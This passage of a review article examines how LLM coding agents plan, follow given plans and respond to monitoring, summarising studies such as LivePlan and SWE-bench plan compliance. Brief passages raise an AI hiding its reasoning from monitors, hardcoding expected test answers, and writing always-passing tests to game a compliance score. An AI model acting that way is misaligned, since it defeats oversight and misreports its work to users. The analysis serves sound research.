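How much it does so in Astra is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models but said it still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. The seven-step figure was measured on GPT-5.4, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do without written reasoning.

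### How much of the reasoning exists before the model writes it

A model that writes out its reasoning might still have settled the whole path beforehand. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in written chains of thought on 12 kinds of task. They used probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer from the model's activations at each token. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained to reason on those tasks.

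In one task, parity, the models had to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. They solve it by counting through the list. All the digits are in the prompt from the start, so in principle the answer could be present in the activations before any counting. For the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, about chance, and 0.97 after the last. Qwen3-32B showed a similar jump, from 0.51 to 0.94.

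Upcoming words were almost as hard to predict. Even in the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two positions. The probes predicted further ahead on parity and on a task about following connections round a loop, because the written reasoning there repeats a fixed pattern. They could also predict the length of the reasoning on parity, but a longer list takes longer to count, so this doesn't require the model to have a plan. They predicted the length poorly on the loop task, where it depends on the route.

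On knowledge and common-sense questions, by contrast, the probes could often detect the answer within the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression rather than a finished line of reasoning, because answers read by the probes at that stage were less accurate than those the model gave when told to answer immediately. The early signal was still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. When they let Qwen3-32B do so wherever the signal was confident, it skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

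This helps reconcile the result with the early tool-call decisions described in the previous section. Whether to call a tool is a single choice that a model can often make from surface features of the request, while a count or a route has to be built up in steps. A probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the probe can't read. But the failure on parity fits the star-graph result well, and the two experiments use different methods.

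### Choosing the next step because it looks good

Written reasoning lets a model take as many steps as its budget allows. It doesn't guarantee that the early steps suit the later ones. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, a rule that always takes the action that scores best at the moment:

π(s) = the action a with the highest score r(s, a)

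where s is the current situation. Take the faulty line 42 of main.py again, and suppose that a function in another file has begun to return numbers where it used to return text, so that twenty other lines now fail in the same way. The error message names line 42. Editing that line looks like the best move and makes the message disappear. Repairing the function looks less promising at first, and solves everything.

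Wang and colleagues prove that the damage from such greedy choices has no upper limit. Whenever the score ranks action *a* above action *b*, there is a possible world where *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads to a reward of any chosen size. Beam search, which keeps several candidate paths, doesn't help in the worst case, because enough high-scoring dead ends can push the good path out of the beam. Simulating just one step ahead is enough in some worlds where every greedy rule fails. The proofs show that such worlds exist, but whether software projects resemble them has to be tested empirically.

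The main experiments used questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which person directed which film. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain the answer, so that it couldn't fail for lack of information. They also marked traps, which are first moves that score well at once but lead nowhere. Their remedy, FLARE, simulates several possible futures about three steps deep, has a language model judge each outcome, and uses that judgement to evaluate the first move that led there. It then makes only one move before planning again from the new position.

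| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error | Correct on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The last column is an average over four models and two agent designs. The first move mattered most. The differences between methods disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start correctly, and all of the methods failed when forced into a trap. The small LLaMA-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o without it in one agent design (73.9% to 68.6%) and tied with it in the other.

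The evidence that lookahead helps is good. The claim that reasoning is inherently greedy is weaker, because the experiment's baseline agent is designed to choose each move by its immediate score. A model with a long chain of thought can look ahead by writing "if I edit line 42, the other twenty lines will still fail". LLaMA and GPT-4o were not trained to do this kind of long reasoning.

In Wang and colleagues' results on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a plain ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and the same agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any search program. They count its thinking as partial lookahead. That seems right, and it makes the line between reasoning and planning much less sharp than their title suggests.

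FLARE also needs a way to try out possible actions and see their results. A coding agent can do this by editing a copy of the project and running the tests there, but each trial uses tokens and actions.

### Long solutions with no choices in them

Models can fail to produce long solutions even when there are no choices to make. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a single box between them. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. The models had to write out every move, and an answer counted only if it matched the solution exactly.

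The reasoning models DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B did reasonably well on short corridors. Their accuracy fell steadily beyond about 25 moves and collapsed in the longest corridors. In many of the failed attempts on long corridors, the models repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

Monti and colleagues attribute most of the decline to counting. If a model loses its place with probability p at each square, it gets through a corridor of length n with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 2%, the model succeeds 60% of the time for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. An experiment with a conventional planning program confirmed the diagnosis. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor, and the program worked out the moves. Accuracy improved modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length and the program solved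 the wrong puzzle.

The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can keep an exact count over a long stretch of near-identical symbols, and it is a weak test of foresight. Keeping count is closer to executing a known plan, which a later section covers. The threshold of 25 moves comes from tests of three models from 2025, two of them at a medium reasoning setting. Better counting alone would raise it, and so would a tool that the experiment didn't provide, since a coding agent can measure the corridor with one line of Python. Reports of Astra's mental arithmetic suggest that newer models may well do better, but mathematics problems don't test this kind of counting, so they can't be used to estimate by how much.

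### What this implies for a long program

Suppose an agent has to add a feature by editing thirty files, and the right edit to each file depends on choices made in earlier ones. In the measurements above, models up to GPT-5.4 could work through a handful of dependent steps without writing them down, and Astra perhaps more, so the agent can't have worked out the thirtieth edit when it makes the first. It can have a rough idea of the finished feature, particularly if it has seen many similar ones in training, just as the early signal on knowledge questions gave the gist of an answer without the reasoning.

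The agent writes down part of the remaining plan in its chain of thought, in a list of steps, or in the code itself, since a half-finished function constrains what can follow. The model computes the other part afresh at each step from whatever is in its context. Recomputing works only while the necessary text is still there, and it may give a different result once new test output or file contents have arrived. An agent can therefore depart from its early plan without deciding to, because the later part of that plan did not yet exist in any detail.

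When an agent's written plan says "update the remaining files", that may be an accurate report of everything the model had planned. Given these experiments, we would expect plans to be vague about late steps, so vagueness there is not in itself a sign that the agent is withholding something.

The limits are less reassuring about intentions that need little planning. A model could intend from the first token, without any chain of steps, to make the tests pass by writing the expected answers into the code. It would reach the depth limit only if carrying out that intention took many dependent steps, such as keeping thirty files consistent with a false explanation.

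## Whether coding agents follow a plan they are given

Even if a model can't plan thirty edits ahead, someone else can give it the order of work, usually as a short, general plan in the agent's system prompt.

Liu and colleagues compared plans of this kind with what agents did in 21,120 trajectories. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source harness for fixing reported bugs, mainly on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They kept the harness the same and varied the model and the plan. The models were GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model; DeepSeek-V3, an open general-purpose model; and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model.

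SWE-agent's standard plan has the four phases described earlier: navigate, reproduce, patch and validate. The researchers also tried seven variations. Three removed either the whole plan, the reproduction phase or the validation phase. Two added either regression tests (running the project's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken) or a written summary at the end. One moved reproduction to after the patch, and one kept the standard plan but repeated it every five steps.

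### From a trajectory to a score

A program first assigns each action to a phase. Reading files counts as navigation and editing the application's code counts as patching. A newly written test counts as reproduction if it comes before the first edit and as validation if it comes after. Running the project's existing tests counts as neither, so under the standard plan it is an extra activity. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

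Three ratios then compare the phases in the run with those in the plan:

coverage = plan phases that occur in the run / phases in the plan

order = plan phases that occur in the right relative order / phases in the plan

fidelity = phases in the plan / (phases in the plan + kinds of out-of-plan activity in the run)

The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

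A single low ratio lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Only the first occurrence of each phase counts toward the order, so an agent can go back and patch again without losing points.

The two faulty runs from the first section show how compliance is calculated. The run that reproduced the bug before navigating has all four phases, three of them in the right relative order. If it contains no out-of-plan activity, its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91. The run that only navigated and patched covers half the plan, and since a missing phase can't be in the right place, its order ratio is also one half. Its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

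Neither run fixed its bug. The second run scores much lower because skipping a phase lowers two of the ratios, while doing a phase out of order lowers only the order ratio. One kind of extra activity reduces a perfect score to 0.93, whether the agent does it once or fifty times.

### Four models with the same plan

Devstral-small came closest to the standard plan on coverage and order, but its overall score was low because it also did many things the plan doesn't list, such as running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did little outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or did them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, as the DeepSeek models tended to do, and often ran existing tests, as Devstral-small did. Liu and colleagues consider running existing tests useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

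Overall, compliance with the plan was significantly higher in runs that fixed the bug. GPT-5 mini was the exception, with higher compliance on the issues it failed to solve. On easier bugs it tends to go straight from navigation to the patch, and on harder ones it follows the plan more closely, including the reproduction phase. Since it is also more likely to fail on harder bugs, its higher compliance in failed runs doesn't show that following the plan did any harm.

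Difficulty could also distort the comparison for the other models, but in the opposite direction. An agent that gets stuck looking for a bug may never reach validation, and this failure then lowers its score.

Compliance also seems only weakly linked to success under the four plans that add or remove a phase. The average compliance of solved and unsolved runs differed by at most 0.04 for GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral-small. The gap was wide only for DeepSeek-R1, at 0.13 to 0.31, and many of its unsolved runs ended early for a reason that has little to do with planning.

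### What changes when the plan changes

Changing the plan tests whether it influenced the agents at all. The table leaves out DeepSeek-R1, for reasons given below it.

| Change to the standard plan | Issues solved by GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small | Issues solved by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan removed | Slightly fewer | Substantially fewer |
| Reproduction removed | Notably fewer | Fewer |
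| Validation removed | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini; Devstral-small less affected than by losing reproduction | Slightly fewer |
| Regression tests added at the start and end | Minimal drop | Clear drop |
| Summary added at the end | Little change | Little change |
| Reproduction moved to after the patch | Moderately fewer | 196, up from 191 |
| Plan repeated every five steps | More | More |

Almost any change to the prompt disrupted DeepSeek-R1's output. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase, the model wrote tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, and the harness ended the runs after repeated format errors. Adding the summary caused the same failure in 413 cases. The summary comes after the bug-fixing, so it is unlikely to have affected how the model fixed bugs. More likely, the altered prompt itself caused the formatting errors. DeepSeek-R1's results under these plans are therefore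 poor evidence about planning, although Liu and colleagues count some of them in support of their general findings.

Chance also affects the results. In three runs with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini got the same result each time on only 401 of the 497 issues, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 323. Reordering gained DeepSeek-V3 five issues overall, but on those 323 its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%.

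The most surprising result, that models solved some issues only without a plan, shrinks under the same check. GPT-5 mini solved 34 such issues, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11, but allowing for chance reduced these counts to 4, 16, 4 and 7. In the runs inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a reproduction test, the test was wrong, and the model kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The trajectories don't show whether the model already knew the patch from its training data, a problem called data contamination, or the bug was easier to fix than to reproduce.

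### Workflows learned in training

With no plan in the prompt, the agents received only the bug report and an instruction to make the changes the report required. Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the fix, with some other activity in between. GPT-5 mini did much the same, but often didn't reproduce the bug. The DeepSeek models mostly read some code, edited it and stopped.

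Liu and colleagues conclude that each model learned a workflow in training and reverts to it, and that a given plan helps most when it matches that workflow. Regression tests are the clearest example. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran existing tests unprompted, and adding them to the plan made little difference to how many issues they solved. DeepSeek-V3 didn't usually run them unprompted. When the plan called for them early, their long output filled its context, and it worked on problems with the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

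Reordering the plan's steps shows the same thing. When the plan put bug reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3, which has no strong tendency to reproduce bugs, often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan specified.

The experiment without a plan also shows that an adherence score alone can mislead about how much a plan helps a model. Devstral-small matched the phases of the standard plan best, but its performance fell only slightly without it, so it probably would have worked through many of those phases anyway. DeepSeek-V3 skipped phases, yet its performance fell substantially more, so the plan had been helping even though the model only partly followed it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan keeps the model's reasoning focused on the goal, and point out that the DeepSeek models settled on a patch sooner without one.

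A plan that omits a useful step can also make agents do that step less consistently. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out reproduction and listed only the other three phases. GPT-5 mini followed this shortened plan closely, with a compliance score of about 0.88, and solved notably fewer issues. Liu and colleagues conclude from results like these that an incomplete plan does more damage than no plan. The evidence supports this for these two models and the reproduction phase, but it doesn't seem to hold for DeepSeek-V3, whose performance fell only a little when validation was removed from the plan and a lot when the whole plan was removed.

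The training explanation is plausible but partly conjecture. Nobody trained a model on one workflow and then tested it with another, and the researchers call some of their proposed causes speculation. Their inference that Devstral-small's resilience without a validation phase is a further sign of contamination looks weak. They reason that the model could apparently produce correct patches without checking them. But its fidelity under that plan was only 0.63 to 0.67, so a typical run contained one or two kinds of activity outside the plan. Validation may well have been one of them, because traces of the removed phases persisted in the trajectories.

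These workflows are patterns of behaviour, and the study did not examine activations, so they are not evidence of an internal plan. A model could produce the four phases in order by choosing a likely next action each time. For example, after reading a faulty function, the usual next step is to test or edit it.

### Reminders and corrections

Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan lost influence as a run grew longer, so they repeated it every five steps. Success rose for all the models, and the improvement also appeared on the issues with stable results. Compliance with the plan rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others.

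If three models solved more issues without complying more, the reminders can't have worked only by restoring skipped phases. The researchers observed that reminders also kept agents from drifting off task, for instance into unrelated directories. The compliance score doesn't capture this drift, because reading the wrong files still counts as navigation. None of the eight settings repeated only the bug report, which would have helped show whether the plan itself mattered or any reminder of the task would have worked.

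It is also uncertain whether long contexts were the problem. DeepSeek-V3, the only model whose compliance improved, had short runs, with 27 transitions between actions compared with 179 for Devstral-small. The comparison is not quite fair, because Devstral-small had little room to improve on coverage or order. Still, a plan may influence a model more when it is close to the latest text, even in a fairly short run.

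In a follow-up, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) built LivePlan, which, unlike a fixed reminder, intervenes only when it detects trouble. After the agent proposes an action and before the harness executes it, fixed rules check the trajectory. If the agent is about to submit an unvalidated patch or is stuck in a loop, LivePlan rejects the action, up to five times in a row, and adds advice to the context. For milder signs of trouble, such as a long stretch in one phase, it lets the action through and adds the advice afterwards. The advice is either a standard message or a next step suggested by a stronger model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps.

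LivePlan was compared with simpler versions of itself and with SAGE, a method that replaces the plan altogether. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) introduced SAGE, in which an agent attempts a task and then receives a plan distilled from that attempt for its second try. With GPT-5, SAGE had raised success by 7.2% in relative terms over a strong baseline. The LivePlan comparison used Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose makers tried to keep its tasks out of training data.

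| Help given to the agent | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan only | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| New plan from an earlier attempt (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Standard messages when drift is detected | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Stronger model's advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Stronger model's advice when drift is detected (LivePlan) | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

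LivePlan waits for a sign of trouble before giving advice, and the main benefit was that it spoiled fewer runs that would have succeeded. Advice every five steps rescued about as many failed issues, but it made the three agents fail 16, 11 and 17 issues that they had solved unaided, compared with 2, 2 and 7 with LivePlan. In one of these runs, the agent had just opened the file at the location of the bug when the advisor gave its scheduled advice, which was to keep exploring. The agent explored for five more steps, and by the time the advisor suggested a patch, it had decided to stop.

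Runs with LivePlan followed the standard plan more closely than unaided runs, mostly in coverage and order, but this explains only part of the improvement. For two of the three agents, the advisor was GPT-5.2-Codex, a much stronger model that had read the bug report and could direct the agent to where to look. The standard messages, which don't include such help, account for only about a quarter to two fifths of the improvement. Some of those messages concern loops and long delays, so keeping an agent to its plan accounts for an even smaller share.

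### Harder issues and newer models

The original study also tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, where compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching, and never reached validation. Agents also gave up early on writing reproduction tests, and checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead of new ones.

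That last change lowers the score, though it isn't obviously a fault. Suppose an agent navigates, reproduces, patches and then checks the patch with the project's own tests. It has no validation phase by the study's definition and one extra activity, so its compliance is (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or 0.77. If it had written one trivial new test instead, it would have scored 1.

The sample is also small. The models solved so few of the 266 Python issues that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. This selection favours the standard plan in comparisons of success, because some of the 31 were solved by luck and might not be solved in a second run, whatever the plan. It affects the compliance figures less, but 31 issues are too few to distinguish reliably between plans with similar results.

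All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones now do most serious coding work. The results for MiniMax-M2.5, the most capable agent in the LivePlan experiments, give some idea of how behavior is changing. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected DeepSeek-V3 patching too early, or finishing without a patch or validation, on 80.7% of issues, compared with 43.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 1.9% for MiniMax-M2.5. However, MiniMax-M2.5 spent longer navigating than LivePlan's rules allow on nearly half the issues. LivePlan doesn't count skipping reproduction as a violation, so these figures aren't comparable with the compliance scores. They do suggest that skipping a main phase outright is becoming rare in better coding models, but that agents still get stuck within a phase.

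### When an agent should leave the plan

A stuck agent can be hard to distinguish from a thorough one. LivePlan sets its limit at seven consecutive steps in one phase because the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps in solved runs and 7.61 in unsolved ones. Those averages are close enough that many solved runs must exceed the limit.

One such run involved MiniMax-M2.5. Without LivePlan, the agent navigated the code until step 24, gathered what it needed and fixed the bug. With LivePlan, it received correct advice at step 14 to start editing, which named all five places that needed changes. The agent followed part of the advice, but later decided that one of its correct edits was wrong, reversed it and submitted an incomplete patch. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's inability to follow good advice. But the agent had solved the same issue when it was allowed to read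 for longer, so it may have needed the delay that triggered the warning.

Following a wrong plan can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise solve. In the SAGE comparison, an agent was given the advisor's new plan, which was to write a class in a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch, though it had solved the same issue under the standard plan. General plans avoid this error because a step such as "find the relevant code" doesn't name a file. They can still include unhelpful steps. For example, a plan may include writing a reproduction test when the agent can't write a valid one and would do better to continue without it.

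The compliance score counts a skipped reproduction test and a skipped validation step equally, even when one matters more. In the main.py example, the user has already reported a TypeError and line 42 shows the cause, so an agent loses almost nothing by skipping the reproduction test. Skipping validation after the edit is riskier, because the same error may occur elsewhere.

Extra work can also be justified. LivePlan sometimes lowered an agent's fidelity to the plan because the advisor had recommended regression tests that the plan didn't list. Those runs succeeded, so the researchers judged the departure productive. That judgement is easier to make afterwards than while the agent is working, and success doesn't prove that the extra tests helped.

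For reasons like these, Liu and colleagues present compliance as a signal for understanding how an agent reached its result, not as an objective to maximise. Developers can use low scores to choose which runs to read. If compliance were the target, an agent could easily score well without doing the work, because the labels record only that a test was written and run, not whether it tests anything. The agent could write a test that always passes, run it before and after the patch, and score 1 without ever reproducing the bug.

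## Whether agents carry out the plans they write

An agent that writes its own plan might be expected to follow it, because it can choose steps that suit the task and its usual way of working. Oota and colleagues measured how often agents do this by running three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, and two sets of web-browsing tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

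Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it ran a ReAct loop without a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan before starting, and the plan stayed in its context, but nothing enforced it. In the third, which Oota and colleagues call routing, the model began by naming only a type of plan, and a fixed program passed the task to an executor built for that type. The executor had the model write the plan and then issued the steps itself, so the plan determined what the program did next.

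### Four planning modes

In one version of the main.py bug, line 42 fails because a function in another file has started returning numbers instead of text. The four planning modes would handle this bug differently.

In predefined mode, the model writes the whole plan at the start. For example, it might plan to read line 42, convert the number there to text, and then look for similar lines. If it reads the code and finds that the function is at fault, the remaining steps stay the same. In sequential mode, the model can revise the plan after every step, so it could drop the edit to line 42 and repair the function instead.

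Hierarchical mode divides the job into subgoals, such as finding the cause, repairing it and checking other callers, then splits each subgoal into single tool calls for separate workers. In search mode, the model writes up to four competing plans, such as converting the number at line 42 or repairing the function. A worker tries each plan on a fresh copy of the project, and a model picks the best attempt without seeing the benchmark's test results.

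### How often the planned order survived

For the unenforced plans, a program matched each step that called for an action to the actions in the trajectory. A plan counted as kept only if every such step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. Extra actions in between did no harm, but one missing step was enough to fail the plan. On SWE-bench, most plans failed:

| Steps in the written plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
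|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 33.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| 4–5 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–7 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| 8–10 | 21.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| All plans | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The rates fall as plans get longer, except at eight to ten steps, where Gemma-4's rises slightly and DeepSeek-V4's rises to 21.2%, a figure that varied widely between runs. Overall rates were 22% to 27% on ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 42% to 68% on WebArena. (The paper's abstract gives 22% to 45% for the first two and SWE-bench together, which leaves out Gemma-4's 12.1%. Its discussion of WebArena also gives higher rates than its own table.)

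Much of the decline with length follows from the all-or-nothing scoring. If a model had a constant 72% chance of carrying out each step, it would fully carry out about 23% of plans with four or five steps, 12% with six or seven, and 5% with eight to ten. Qwen3.6's results on SWE-bench are close to these figures, so they don't show that it follows the steps of long plans less reliably than those of short ones. On ALFWorld the decline is steeper than a constant rate would produce, with Gemma-4 falling from 49.6% for four or five steps to 4.8% for six or seven.

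The models followed hierarchical plans least often, but those plans had about twice as many steps as the others, so the difference between modes may partly reflect plan length.

The matching is unreliable, because it is often unclear whether a free-form run has followed a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on 71% of them, which gives a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's agreement with each person was similar, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Nobody did this check on the coding tasks.

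Matching rules can also make a small gap look large. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their next actions. Claude Haiku appeared to contradict itself 26.4% of the time when a program extracted the decision from free text, but only 0.7% of the time when the model marked its decision with an explicit tag. The program had often extracted an option that the model mentioned and then rejected. A multi-step plan is harder to match than a single decision, so the 12% to 25% on SWE-bench is best read as a rough estimate.

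### What enforcement changed

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Written plan, unenforced | Best enforced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 79.6% (search) |
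| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |

Writing a plan and leaving it in the context made little difference to task success, but showing the plan again on every turn may work better. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that repeats the plan this way without enforcing it in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Weaker models solved more tasks because they kept going long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models solved about as many as before but at lower cost, mainly because they repeated fewer checks after editing.

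The gains from enforcement are much larger, especially on ALFWorld, and they grew with task length on both ALFWorld and WebArena. But several things changed at once when Oota and colleagues turned enforcement on.

Search mode gets several attempts, so a control run gave the agent without a plan three attempts at each task and had the same judge pick one. On SWE-bench, the control did about as well as search mode (41.0% against 40.0% for DeepSeek-V4, and 30.4% against 29.6% for Qwen3.6), so writing competing plans added nothing beyond trying again. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 reached only 52.6% in the control, against 91.8% in search mode. The agent doesn't know where objects are in that game, and competing plans can send it to different places. Hierarchical mode also reached 84.0% there without the extra attempts.

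Hierarchical mode, the best on SWE-bench, usually uses more tokens than working without a plan. It also gives each worker a short brief containing the original issue, the worker's place in the plan and one action. The brief serves as a reminder of the task at every step, and reminders also helped agents that were given plans. The table is also biased towards enforcement because it shows the best of four modes, chosen after the results were known. DeepSeek-V4's other three modes solved 37.2% to 40.0% of the SWE-bench issues, about the same as with no plan.

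"Enforced" is also a strong word for what the executors do. They fix the order in which workers receive steps, so the researchers count the order as kept by construction and never apply the matching program to these runs. In predefined and hierarchical modes, the workers' prompts describe the step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell them to ignore it if the task needs something else. Workers in search mode may also ignore the plan they are trying out if it doesn't fit the code. The experiment is good evidence that handing out work in pieces can help, but much weaker evidence about whether the workers followed the plan.

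*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) kept the task the same and varied only how strongly the task's current state affected the agent. A simulated user assigned a ten-step purchasing project, then asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each step once, at the right time, and a single mistake failed the whole episode.

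| What the agent received | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist on every turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction on every turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

These results are for Qwen3-235B. Without reasoning, it repeated finished steps even when its checklist marked them as done. With reasoning, the differences shrank and the gate was no longer significantly better than the instructions. Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the instructions designed to stop a wrong action, while the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. *TAPE* (2026), another method that constrains execution, also helped most with weaker models and on harder tasks. For the strongest current models, a clear instruction at the right moment may therefore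 provide most of the benefit of enforcement.

### Plans too large for the action budget

Oota and colleagues' experiment limited each task to 24 actions, which is tight for coding. The successful MiniMax-M2.5 run in the previous section was still reading code at step 24.

The limit hardly affected short plans. Sequential plans on ALFWorld had about four steps, and the models completed all of them, though the setup partly guarantees this because the model can rewrite the remaining steps. Hierarchical plans on ALFWorld had 10 to 13 units of work. The models completed 79% to 85% of the units but finished the entire plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

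On SWE-bench, agents left a far larger share of their plans unfinished. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 units, of which it completed two, or 16% by the researchers' measure. Qwen3.6 completed 27%. Hierarchical mode still solved the most issues, even though almost no run finished its plan.

One likely reason is that a bug fix needs only a few of the planned steps. Another is that the models sometimes planned to run tests, which the researchers had blocked the agents from doing. In one hierarchical plan for a bug in Django, a web framework, four of the eleven steps involve running tests. The researchers used this plan as a model example because only hierarchical mode had solved that issue, and had done so twice.

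An agent can therefore fix a bug while leaving most of its plan undone. This is more harmful in ordinary work than it appears on a benchmark, because the checks usually come at the end of the plan. A user who reads the plan and sees a working patch could easily assume that the agent also looked for other affected code.

### Good plans and successful runs

A language model also rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The ratings barely predicted which runs would succeed. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation. DeepSeek-V4's unenforced and sequential plans both averaged 2.84, but it succeeded in 48% of tasks with unenforced plans and 64% with sequential plans. With search plans, which averaged 2.53, it succeeded in 91%.

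Bad planning can still hurt performance. Most of the plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and the judge couldn't know where the objects were. *PEAR* (2025) varied the planning model and got a very different result. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the system's performance fell to about 30%, even when a stronger model carried out the plan. With a strong planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash carrying out the plan, performance was around 50%. Serious flaws in a plan evidently matter, but a judge reading plans in advance can't tell much about the differences among those that look reasonable.

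Coding plans also tend to leave out important details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked agents' work against the information a complete plan should contain. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode showed the same decline. Enforcing such a plan would direct the worker to the right file but leave the difficult parts of the change unspecified.

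### When enforcing a plan does harm

The previous section showed that giving a model an incomplete plan can be worse than giving it none. Requiring an agent to follow its plan makes a bad plan harder to abandon. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 completed 45.5% of tasks with no plan and 47.2% with a plan it didn't have to follow, but only 37.2% when it had to follow a predefined plan without revising it. The model writes the predefined plan before it has seen the pages it will have to use. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that revised their plans after exploring a site completed more of their subgoals, even though the new plans were less similar to human-written ones.

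Zhang and colleagues measured the harm from errors directly by corrupting the record that their gate relied on. Success fell from 98% to 72% with about one error per episode, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with six or seven. When another model reworded the user's requests, the program that matched requests to steps went wrong on just over 2% of turns, yet success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. With instructions alone, success fell from 92% to 58%, because the agent followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Results with the checklist, which didn't depend on the matching, barely changed.

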